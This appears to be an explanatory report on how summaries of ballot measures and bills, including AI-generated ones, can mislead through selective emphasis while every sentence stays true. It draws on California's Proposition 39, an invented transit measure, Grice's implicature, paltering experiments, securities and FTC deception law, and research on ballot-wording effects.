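# Misleading but Literally True Framing in AI Summaries of Ballot Measures and Legislation

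## Ballot titles, bill summaries and the AI tools that now write them

California's Attorney General wrote two official titles for Proposition 39, a voter identification amendment on the state's November 2026 ballot. The first, "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements", appeared on the petitions that supporters circulated and again in the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Shirley N. Weber, Ph.D., Assigns Numbers to November Ballot* (2026). The later title, "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification", headed the measure's pages in the state's voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Proposition 39*).

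Both titles can be true. The amendment would have added identification and citizenship checks, and a citizen who came to a polling place without identification could not have voted there. The summaries under the two titles differ in the same way. In the first, the Attorney General began with what voters already have to do, which includes declaring their citizenship under penalty of perjury, and listed the identification cards that the state would provide on request. The second summary has no mention of the cards. It does have a point missing from the first: a mail ballot would not count if the number on the envelope failed to match the number in the voter's registration. Someone who read only the first version would have a different idea of the amendment from someone who read only the second, and it is hard to point to a false sentence in either. (Supporters did call the second version false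 and misleading, but a judge rejected their petition, according to Carroll (2026), in *Judge OKs Voter ID Prop 39 ballot language*.)

Checking each sentence against the source cannot show whether an accurate summary is fair, because the unfairness comes from which facts the writer chose, where they appear and how much space they get. Selective emphasis means giving true facts on one side of a dispute more space, prominence or force than those on the other. A summary that favors one side has a slant, whether or not anyone intended it. The problem is as old as official summaries, but it has become more pressing now that voters and legislators get so many of their summaries from AI.

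### The official texts and their authors

A ballot measure is a proposed law or constitutional change that voters decide directly. Some measures are initiatives, which private sponsors draft and qualify for the ballot by collecting signatures. Legislatures refer others to the voters. The ballot title, which some states call a label or a question, is the short official description that voters see on the ballot. An official summary is a longer description that a public officer writes for petitions, ballots or voter guides. A voter guide is a state booklet or website that contains the summary and other material, often including arguments from each side.

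States differ in who writes the title. The Attorney General writes it in California, the Secretary of State in some other states, and a three-member title board in Colorado. Elsewhere the sponsors draft their own title, and a legislature that refers a measure to the voters often writes the title itself. Few of these authors are disinterested, since most attorneys general are elected partisans and sponsors want their measure to pass. Colorado and California set the title before anyone collects signatures, while Michigan sets it afterward. California's early title may differ from the one voters see on the ballot, as Proposition 39 shows.

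California's voter guide has more authors than most readers probably notice. *Answer to Verified Petition for Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), a court filing from the Proposition 39 case, describes what the Attorney General and Legislative Analyst contribute. The guide itself and the Secretary of State's June announcement list the other contributions.

| Text | Where readers find it | Author in California |
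|---|---|---|
| Circulating title and summary | Petitions | Attorney General |
| Ballot title and summary | Voter guide | Attorney General |
| Ballot label | The ballot | Attorney General |
| Analysis, short fiscal statement, explanation of a yes and a no vote | Voter guide | Legislative Analyst, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser |
| Arguments and rebuttals | Voter guide | Supporters and opponents; no official agency checks their accuracy |
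| Digest | Bills and measures from the legislature | Legislative Counsel, the legislature's lawyers |

The title matters most because it has the most readers. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers and their staffs, wrote in 2003 that most voters never read more than the title and summary of an initiative. This is plausible given how much there is to read. The June announcement listed at least fourteen statewide measures for November 2026, and Proposition 39 alone fills six pages of the guide, not counting its legal text, which appears some eighty pages later.

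Bills need summaries for much the same reason, since legislators vote on far more text than they can read. In Congress, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service summarizes bills for members and the public. Members' offices, committees, lobbyists, advocacy groups and companies that sell bill-tracking services also write summaries.

California's Legislative Counsel writes digests that describe existing law first, then what the bill would change. The digest for Proposition 5, on recall elections, explains how California now replaces a recalled governor before describing the proposal, under which the Lieutenant Governor would take over. This order keeps readers from getting a wrong impression because they don't know the current law, but it also makes the digests longer. The digest for Proposition 2, on the state's budget reserves, runs to several hundred words of percentages and cross-references,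 and few voters will probably finish it.

### What a summary has to leave out

In the guide, the Legislative Analyst used six headings to describe what Proposition 39 would do, including citizenship checks on registered voters, identification for voting in person and by mail, a free state voter card and regular audits. A title of eight or nine words has room for one or two of these. The writer has to leave out the rest, and requiring the title to be accurate doesn't determine which ones.

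Two tax measures on the same ballot show how differently one office can frame similar proposals. The Attorney General's circulating title for Proposition 3 began with "Provides permanent funding for schools and healthcare" and mentioned the tax on high incomes second. "Makes temporary tax on high incomes permanent" would have been shorter and just as accurate. Proposition 40 was a one-time tax of up to 5% on people and trusts with more than $1 billion in covered assets, with 90% of the money going to health care. Its title, "Imposes one-time tax on certain individuals and trusts", omitted both the health care funding and the $1 billion threshold. An opponent of new taxes could fairly complain about the first title, and a supporter about the second.

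An AI summary involves the same choices, but it is harder to find out how they came about. A large language model (LLM, or "model") is an AI system that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to follow requests and to give answers that score well with human or automated raters. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program for exchanging messages with a model. When someone asks for a summary, the model generates it a word or part of a word at a time, based on everything already in the conversation. Which provisions it treats as most important depends on its training, the wording of the request and the documents it has to work from, because the procedure itself includes no rule for ranking them.

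An AI summary of a ballot measure depends heavily on whether the user supplies the measure's text. If the user pastes in the full text, the model can draw on it, and the user can check the summary against it afterward. A model given only the measure's name has to rely on its training data, which may contain nothing about a measure that got its number in June. The data may instead cover a different measure with the same number, since California reuses proposition numbers and had earlier Proposition 39s in 2000 and 2012.

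Many chatbots get around this by searching the web and giving the model the results. The summary then depends on which pages the search finds, and a campaign that publishes more has more chances of being found. In *Who should I vote for?*, a 2026 New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the political scientist Yamil Velez warned that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed, and some now publish more material in formats that chatbots pick up easily, such as bullet points.

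### Voters who ask AI

In a February survey by the Pew Research Center, 49% of U.S. adults said they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*), and roughly a quarter said they use them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The size of the increase is approximate because Pew changed the wording of its question between the two surveys. Pew also found that six in ten adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which may matter more here than chatbot use. At least one adult in ten therefore reads AI summaries without using a chatbot.

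Far fewer people use AI for elections, though estimates vary with the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults told Pew in mid-October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from a few weeks earlier in which 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The 21% includes people who only planned to use AI, so the 8% is the safer guide to actual use. It is probably somewhat too low for this report's purpose, because voters who searched for "Prop 39" and read the AI summary above the links may not have counted that as using a chatbot. Even so, 8% of adults is around 20 million people. Neither figure separates ballot measures from candidates, so the number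 of voters who rely on AI for measures is unknown.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) also reports what those users wanted from the chatbots. About three-quarters looked for candidates' positions on issues, 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These percentages come from only 427 people, with a margin of error of nearly six points, but it is plausible that people mostly ask for descriptions and less often for advice.

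Two voters in the Inquirer's story asked Claude for help with their ballots. Rikki Powers, a Democrat in Baltimore, photographed a blank primary ballot, asked for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled out the ballot from the summary. This took an hour, whereas Powers had spent about 20 hours on research the time before. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, sent a picture of a ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude refused at first, because developers train the main chatbots to avoid political opinions. After Taylor asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude described each race and recommended a candidate for mayor.

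An AI tool that refuses to recommend anyone can still mislead through selective emphasis in its descriptions, and readers will have trouble noticing. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, 46% of adults expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 20% found it easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Chatbots also get voting facts wrong, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, but a voter can catch an error such as a wrong deadline by looking it up. Omissions are harder to check because the voter must already know roughly what is missing.

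### Legislators and their staffs

In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defense bill, along with a summary. The first line of the summary contained a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that a staff member had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use such tools. The summary broke no House rule. Without the stray line, readers could not have known that a model had chosen what the summary included.

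Both chambers allow members and staff to use chatbots for official work. The House bought 6,000 licenses for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and about half are now in use. House guidance forbids staff from giving chatbots sensitive information, such as constituents' details, and from using AI to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalize legislation. Many staff members told the Post that they did not know the rules, and nobody the paper asked could name a case of formal discipline. The House's Copilot has one political safeguard, which prevents it from producing text that criticizes a party, politician or political group. This would block an attack on the other side's bill but not a polite summary that left out the bill's main benefit.

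AI is also writing more of the bills themselves. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, citing Politico, reports that congressional staff and outside groups draft legislation with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the House's own drafting lawyers now spend longer fixing those drafts than they would writing the bills from scratch. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes a tool that the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, built to sift documents and generate budget provisions that comply with Senate rules.

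State legislatures have less staff and often no AI policy. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator there, told the Post she has used AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Without AI, a legislator in that position may have no summary to read, or only one from a lobbyist.

Commercial databases are adding AI too. FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, an AI tracker that alerts government clients to new bills, helps them draft legislation and policy reports, and forecasts whether bills will pass. FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government and in dozens of other public bodies, but it has not disclosed which of them use PolicyNote, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*.

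## How a true summary can mislead

Measure A is a city transit measure invented for this example so that readers have no existing opinion of it. Six facts about it are material, meaning they could change a reasonable voter's decision.

| In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|
| Funds night buses on 12 routes | Raises the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5%, about $110 a year for a median household |
| Exempts groceries and medicine | Lets the council move 20% of the revenue to other uses |
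| Expires after ten years | Ends the senior fare discount |

A voter who wants night buses permanently might count the expiry date as a drawback, but most people would probably sort the facts this way. A supporter could summarize the measure like this:

> Measure A funds night buses on 12 routes. Shoppers pay nothing extra on groceries or medicine, and the tax increase expires after ten years. It costs a median household just 30 cents a day, and the council has some flexibility over spending.

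An opponent could write:

> Measure A raises the sales tax to 8.5%, costing a median household about $1,100 over ten years. It ends the senior fare discount and lets the council divert 20% of the revenue to other uses. Supporters say it would fund some night buses.

A writer with no stake in the outcome might produce something closer to this:

> Measure A funds night buses on 12 routes by raising the sales tax from 8.0% to 8.5% for ten years, which costs a median household about $110 a year. Groceries and medicine are exempt. The measure ends the senior fare discount and lets the council move 20% of the revenue to other uses.

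Every sentence in all three summaries is true, assuming that supporters do campaign on the buses. But someone who read only the favorable version would vote without knowing that older riders lose their discount, and someone who read only the hostile version would not know that groceries are exempt. The balanced version covers all six facts in only about ten more words than the others, so saving space is a weak reason for either omission.

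### What counts as misleading

A summary is misleading though literally true when its source supports every claim in it, but a reasonable reader who relied on it would get a false or one-sided idea of a material fact. It counts as misleading only if the writer could have prevented this in roughly the same space. Without that condition, every short summary would count, since all of them leave something out.

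This differs from a factual error, such as giving the new tax rate as 9%, and from hallucination, where a model generates a claim that has no basis in its source, such as a promise to hire 40 drivers. Anyone with the measure's text can catch both by checking one sentence at a time. Automated fact-checkers work in much the same way. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that such a system typically takes a claim and labels it true or false. It would label each sentence of the hostile version true.

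Open advocacy also differs from a misleading summary. If the hostile version appeared on a flyer headed "No on A", readers would know that an opponent wrote it and expect the other side to have something to add. They are more likely to treat the same words as a complete account under the heading "What Measure A does". Harmless simplification is the easiest to distinguish from misleading framing in principle, because it removes only facts that would not change anyone's vote, such as section numbers or the date when the city starts collecting the tax.

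### Seven devices

The favorable and hostile versions differ in seven ways, most of which also appear in real summaries.

- Selection is the choice of which facts appear at all. The favorable version has no mention of the senior discount, and the hostile version has no mention of the exemptions or the expiry date. (The words "over ten years" are there, but they read like a period for adding up the cost.)
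- Emphasis is how much space each side gets. The hostile version spends 35 of its 43 words on drawbacks, compared with 18 of 42 in the favorable version.
- Ordering is what comes first. The buses open one version and close the other, which matters most for readers who stop early.
- Specificity is how precisely the writer describes each fact. "Some flexibility over spending" replaces a figure of 20%, and "some night buses" replaces 12 routes.
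- Word choice covers the connotations of the language. "Flexibility" and "divert" describe the same power of the council, and "just" tells readers that 30 cents is a small amount.
- The choice of baseline is the unit or comparison that makes a number look large or small. A cost of 30 cents a day is the same as $110 a year or $1,100 over ten years. The hostile version also gives the new tax rate without the old one, so a reader who doesn't know the current rate can't tell that the increase is half a percentage point.
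- Attribution is whether the writer states a fact outright or credits it to someone. Measure A itself funds the buses. "Supporters say it would fund" turns a provision of the measure into something that sounds like a campaign promise.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), a benchmark for AI summaries, measures the first five of these, although it calls word choice "framing" and limits specificity to numbers. Its scenarios, like Measure A, have three favorable facts and three adverse ones. In one example, a writer changes a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900", which keeps the figure accurate but makes it seem smaller. *JANUS* would probably count many cases of baseline and attribution as framing too, but keeping the categories separate is useful because the remedies differ. An editor can fix "just" by deleting it but has to restore a missing tax rate.

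Selection seems the hardest device for a reader to resist. A skeptical voter can ignore the word "just" or multiply 30 cents by 365, but cannot account for a fare discount that the summary omits.

### Why readers fill the gaps

Many readers of the favorable version will assume that Measure A leaves bus fares alone, though no sentence in it supports that. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) explained how people draw such conclusions and introduced the term "implicature" for meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it.

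Grice's explanation assumes that conversation is normally cooperative. Listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to stay relevant and to be clear. Grice called these expectations maxims. Suppose a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passerby answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passerby thought it was closed, so the driver concludes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell.

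Readers can also infer meaning from what is left out. In another example from *Logic and Conversation*, a teacher recommends a pupil for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only the pupil's English and attendance at tutorials. The reader knows the teacher could have said more and concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The teacher wants the reader to notice the omission, but Grice also described people who break a maxim quietly and warned that they are sometimes "liable to mislead".

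The favorable summary of Measure A quietly breaks the maxim of giving enough information. Readers' unstated reasoning would go roughly like this. A summary gives a measure's main effects, and ending a fare discount would be a main effect of a bus measure. The summary doesn't mention fares, so they probably stay the same. Each step is sensible, but the conclusion is false because Measure A ends a fare discount.

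Grice pointed out that what someone says can be true while the implicature is false, and that speakers can cancel some implicatures by adding a clause. A writer could warn readers not to assume that fares stay the same by adding a line such as "This summary covers the bus service and leaves out several other provisions." But that line takes twelve words, and a writer with that much room could mention the discount instead.

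When readers can see a reason for an omission, they take it into account. In Grice's example, someone asks where a friend lives, hears "Somewhere in the South of France", and assumes that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, a voter who knows that a state limits its ballot titles to a dozen words may attribute an omission to the limit. But few voters know about such limits, and a chatbot usually has room for more detail unless the user asks for a short answer.

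### Whether misleading is any better than lying

Philosophers use the same distinction to separate misleading from lying. According to a review of Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Saul defines a lie roughly as saying something you believe to be false while vouching for its truth. Metaphor, irony and slips of the tongue don't count. Her example is President Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship". The present tense made the statement true because the relationship had already ended, but many listeners took it to mean there had never been one. On this definition, Clinton misled people without lying, and the campaigns in both slanted summaries of Measure A would be doing the same.

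Most people feel that misleading is at least somewhat better than lying. One defense, which Jonathan Adler drew from Kant, is that listeners are rational adults responsible for their own inferences. On this view, a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while a misleader shares responsibility with the listener. Saul answers by comparing two mugging victims. One keeps to safe streets, and the other walks through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet in plain view. The careless victim helped bring about the crime, but the mugger is just as guilty. The reviewer found the analogy unsettling because a misled listener actively forms the false belief, while a mugging victim doesn't have to do anything.

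Saul concludes that misleading is generally no better than lying, and argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie, except in certain very special contexts. In *Better Lie*, Clea Rees goes further and argues that misleading is generally worse because it exploits more of the listener's trust. A liar relies on the listener to accept an assertion, but a misleader also relies on the listener to work out an unstated meaning in good faith.

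Others defend the ordinary view. Webber (2023) holds that we should generally treat lying as morally worse than misleading. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler offers a new reason for this, arguing that a language works only because its speakers generally keep to a convention of truthfulness. A liar benefits from that convention without helping to maintain it, which is unfair to everyone else who uses the language. In Berstler's example, Judith dislikes her brother's cake but tells him that it is the best dessert she has had all week, which is true because her only other dessert was a burned baking experiment. Judith keeps to the convention, so she avoids this unfairness, but Berstler still thinks that misleading of her sort is usually wrong.

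The dispute matters more for how much to blame a writer than for what a voter believes. Even if lying is worse, a misleading summary can distort someone's vote just as much. Adler's defense also seems weaker for summaries than for conversation. People read a summary to avoid reading the source, but they would probably have to read the source to correct a wrong inference about fares. Rees's argument seems stronger for summaries, because the reader has to trust the writer's choice of facts as well as their accuracy.

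### Experiments on paltering

Paltering is the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on its use in negotiations. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which means making a false statement, and from lying by omission, which means passively failing to correct someone's mistake.

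In their face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of land worth over $60 million for commercial development but at most $44 million for ordinary housing. Research assistants played the buyers from scripts. When a seller asked whether the buyer planned commercial development, the buyer admitted it, falsely claimed to be planning housing, or paltered by saying, "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and, after learning the truth, rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

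| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest acceptable price | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter deceived nearly as many sellers as the lie and saved the buyer nearly as much money. The differences were not statistically significant on any of the three measures. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of the true sentence itself. Sellers knew beforehand that the buyer's firm built housing, and there was no comparison group in which buyers declined to answer, so some sellers may have relied on what they already assumed.

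People also seem more comfortable with paltering than with lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 online participants to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. Some chose between the truth and a lie, and others between the truth and a palter about how smoothly the car drives. Paltering was less likely than lying to produce a sale (60% versus 80%, with 30% for honesty), but 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. In a pilot study, 52% of 184 executives admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% admitted to lying.

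The executives' figures call for caution because one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the data for each study, three of the four other authors say that Gino helped collect data only for this pilot study. The fourth, Zeckhauser, does not know. The main experiments therefore seem unaffected.

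The people who paltered judged themselves much more kindly than their targets did. In an online negotiation between 98 pairs, Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. The buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, while their sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest paltered anyway. This suggests that writers may not catch their own slant. A writer who checks a slanted summary only for false statements will probably approve it, and so will an editor who does the same.

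In the last experiment, 255 participants played sellers who had paltered about a car's engine. They rated their own ethics 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine, and 3.4 if the buyer had not. A voter who asks a chatbot what a measure does is also asking a direct question, so an evasive answer may seem worse than the same words on a leaflet. None of these experiments involved summaries or voting, and negotiators probably expect more gamesmanship than voters do. Experiments on the wording of ballot measures give more direct evidence of how much presentation changes votes.

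### Two legal tests that go beyond literal truth

US law has long dealt with true but misleading statements, mostly in commerce. Rule 10b-5(b), a securities regulation, forbids companies to misstate a material fact when people buy or sell securities, or to omit one if the omission makes their other statements misleading.

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the limits of this rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil that contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency decided to cap the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. Moab Partners sued, arguing that a separate regulation had required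 Macquarie to disclose the risk.

The Court ruled unanimously that failing to disclose something is not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court called such statements half-truths because they "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing and the silence has no special significance. Courthouse News reported that Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling the parents nothing is a pure omission, and telling them "I had dessert" is a half-truth.

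A summary can hardly be a pure omission, because it already describes the measure. It is harder to decide which missing facts make it a half-truth, and the Court left that question open. According to the favorable summary, Measure A funds night buses. The council's power to move 20% of the revenue directly qualifies that claim, so replacing the figure with "some flexibility" comes close to a half-truth. The senior discount has little to do with the funding claim, so omitting it creates a half-truth only if readers also take the summary to list the measure's main effects. They reasonably would under a heading such as "What Measure A does".

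The test for deceptive advertising handles this more easily because it starts from the whole text. The FTC (1983), the federal agency that polices advertising, listed three conditions for deception in a policy statement that still guides its work. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer it would mislead must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The agency says it examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately" to judge the net impression, which is what a typical reader believes after reading the whole text.

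Several details of the FTC's approach apply well to summaries. Accurate information further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Qualifications must be prominent and unambiguous, as the FTC (2016) later repeated. When an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. By that standard, the favorable version of Measure A would be much worse in a senior center's newsletter than in a student newspaper.

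The test also protects writers from unreasonable complaints. An advertiser is not liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also says that not all omissions are deceptive, even when the missing information would benefit consumers. It asks how important the information is, how much the public already knows and whether people can get it elsewhere. Two honest reviewers could still disagree about the answers.

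### Whether misleading requires intent

The two legal tests differ on intent. A private plaintiff under Rule 10b-5 has to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The FTC's three conditions do not include intent, but the agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the advertiser intended it.

Suppose a voter gives a chatbot the full text of Measure A and asks for a summary without hinting at a preference, and the model generates the favorable version word for word. On an intent-based definition, a text is misleading only if someone used it to create a false belief. The voter wanted an honest answer, the developer may never have heard of Measure A, and nothing in the exchange suggests that the model intended to mislead. The summary would therefore not be misleading under this definition, even though the same text would be if it came from a campaign office.

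An intent-based definition separates deceivers from people who made an honest mistake, which matters for blame and punishment, and it fits the ordinary meaning of paltering. But intent is hard to prove even with human writers, and the negotiation experiments suggest that people who palter often think of themselves as fairly honest. When a model writes the summary, the definition also doesn't address the voter's problem, which is being misled.

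Grice's theory has the same difficulty, because it requires a speaker who implies something to think that the listener can work it out. If the model has no such thought, its summary may not strictly have an implicature. Readers will still draw the same conclusion about fares, because they interpret the text as they would a person's words.

Under a reader-based definition, whether a summary is misleading depends on what a reasonable reader would believe after reading it. The verdict is the same for the campaign's text and the model's text, and researchers can test it by showing people a summary and asking them what the measure does. Giannouris and colleagues' definition of distortion is similar in one respect, since it requires neither a false statement nor an explicitly deceptive one. They compare what a model writes with and without an institutional goal in its instructions, so they don't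 need to know what the model intended.

The reader-based definition has drawbacks too. Readers differ in what they already know, so the same summary may mislead a newcomer to the city but not a regular bus passenger. Readers may also hold mistaken beliefs that no writer could have foreseen, so the definition needs to specify a reasonable reader. Berstler also notes that you have normally "misled" someone only if they end up deceived. Waiting for proof of deception would be useless before an election, but the FTC's wording, "likely to mislead", doesn't require such proof.

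The reader-based definition works better for judging a summary. Intent still matters afterward, when someone has to decide whether to correct a mistake, retrain a model or punish a campaign.

### Hard cases

Sometimes length alone explains an omission. "Funds night buses by raising the sales tax to 8.5%" is a ten-word title that covers the main benefit and the main cost. It leaves out the senior discount, but it would be harsh to call it misleading, because including the discount would mean cutting something more important. "Funds night buses on 12 routes and expires after ten years" is one word longer and doesn't mention the tax, though the writer had room for it. Comparing a summary with the best alternative of the same length is therefore a fairer test than counting what is missing.

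A narrow question changes what a good answer contains. If a voter asks only how Measure A would change bus service, an answer about the 12 routes can reasonably leave out the grocery exemption. It is less clear whether the answer can leave out the senior discount, since some people would count fares as part of the service. The tax is not part of the service, but a voter who hears about new buses that sound free might well want to know who pays for them. A short closing sentence saying that the measure also changes taxes and fares would probably be enough.

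Choosing a baseline is difficult even for a writer with no preference. The source lists Measure A's cost as $110 a year, and repeating that figure is the safest choice, but some households budget by the week or month. Costs and benefits also have no natural order. The balanced version puts the buses first and the council's spending power last, and both campaigns could complain about that. Small choices like these are unavoidable, and they become a problem mainly when most of them favor the same side.

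Giving benefits and drawbacks equal space can mislead. If a measure had five serious drawbacks and one minor benefit, a summary that gave each side half the words would make the measure look more balanced than it is.

The source may also be slanted. California's first official summary of Proposition 39 left out the rule on mismatched mail ballots, so an AI tool that condensed that summary faithfully would omit the rule too. The AI summary would be accurate and complete relative to its source, but voters would have to read the text of the measure to learn a material fact about what the proposition did.

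## How much wording changes voters' choices

Researchers usually study this question as a matter of framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman's widely used 1993 definition describes framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes one view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. By this definition, both campaigns' summaries of Measure A are frames, and so is the balanced one. The effect on an election depends on how many votes change when one frame replaces another.

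### Same facts or different facts

Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. In the best-known example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against an imaginary disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first program.

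Ted Rossier found a similar effect in a 2016 online experiment, which The Journalist's Resource summarizes in *Ballot measures* (2022). Each of 502 adults read one of two descriptions of a hypothetical tax increase for public education. Support was 60% when the increase was described as an additional "one cent per dollar" and about 33% when it was described as "a 22 percent increase". The two descriptions are equivalent if the existing tax is about 4.5 cents per dollar. Measure A's sales tax increase could likewise be described as half a percentage point or as about 6%.

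Emphasis framing, which Braidwood (2016) calls issue framing in *You Want To Spend My Money How?*, stresses different facts. Ballot summaries mostly involve this kind because the writer has to leave out most of the measure. Even the two titles of California's Proposition 39, which are close to equivalence framing, differ in emphasis. A requirement to show identification is much the same as a ban on voting without it, but only the first title mentions citizenship checks.

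This difference affects whether a voter who changes their mind is being inconsistent. It is inconsistent to like a program described as saving 200 people and dislike the same program described as one in which 400 die. But a voter who supports Measure A after reading about the buses, and opposes it after reading about the senior discount, has responded sensibly to different information. Telling that voter to think harder would not help, because they would still be missing a fact.

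Burnett and Kogan (2015), two political scientists who tested the wording of ballot measures, describe the process with a simple formula:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + v₃w₃ + …

Each v is how good or bad the voter considers one feature of the measure, and each w is that feature's weight in the decision. Suppose a voter rates Measure A's night buses at +4, the tax at −3 and the loss of the senior discount at −2. If each gets a weight of one third, the total is about −0.3 and the voter opposes the measure. If the summary omits the discount, the weights on the buses and the tax rise to one half each, the total becomes +0.5, and the voter supports the measure even though their opinion of each feature is the same.

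### When framing effects weaken

In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman argued that a frame can influence someone only if they understand the consideration it raises and that consideration comes to mind when they decide. People who think carefully, or who hear the other side, also ask whether the consideration is a good reason for their choice, so weak frames often fail to influence them.

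Competing frames of similar strength tend to cancel out, which reduces the effect of wording on voters' choices. Wording also has less effect on people who hold firm opinions or distrust the source. Knowledge can reduce the effect, because informed people tend to have firmer opinions, but it can also increase it, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may not see why a fact matters. For example, a reader who has no idea what else the council might spend the money on will not be bothered by the phrase "lets the council move 20% of the revenue".

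Many ballot measures lack most of the conditions that weaken framing. Barth, Burnett and Parry surveyed more than 1,500 Arkansas adults a week or two before the 2014 and 2016 elections. More than half did not know there would be any measures on the ballot, according to The Journalist's Resource, and only about one voter in four knew of even one specific measure. The rest may first learn about a measure from its title, and they have no competing frame available.

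### Experiments with ballot wording

*State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, describes a 2014 study that found one of the largest effects. Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University showed 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with slightly more than 50% under "Protect Marriage". The gap of about 12 percentage points was enough to change the result.

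The titles mainly affected whether participants voted on the question. Few seem to have switched sides, but abstentions alone can move the result a long way. Suppose that 50 of 100 people favor a marriage ban and 50 oppose it. If everyone votes, the ban gets 50%. If 18 of its supporters skip the question because they feel uneasy about eliminating a right, it gets 32 of 82 votes, or 39%. A study that required everyone to choose yes or no would not detect this effect.

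The effect was pronounced among people without a college education but small or absent among those with one. Hastings and Cann also deliberately used strong frames. "Protect Marriage" is closer to a campaign slogan than to most official titles. Many states forbid argumentative titles, so 12 points is probably near the upper limit for an official title.

Burnett and Kogan used language closer to real ballots. In the summer of 2010, 6,101 members of a national online panel completed their survey, which included two measures. One was modeled on California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage and had carried two different official descriptions. The other would have repealed a ban on public funding of abortions, with some wording adapted from a Washington State measure. The researchers varied the descriptions and, separately, told some participants which prominent interest groups supported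 or opposed each measure.

The wording changed support enough that it could affect an election, even on these two familiar and divisive subjects. But the endorsements greatly reduced the wording's effect. This fits Chong and Druckman's conditions, since a voter who learns that a trusted group opposes a measure has a reason to vote no that doesn't depend on the title. This is encouraging for summary writers, because a list of endorsements takes only a line or two.

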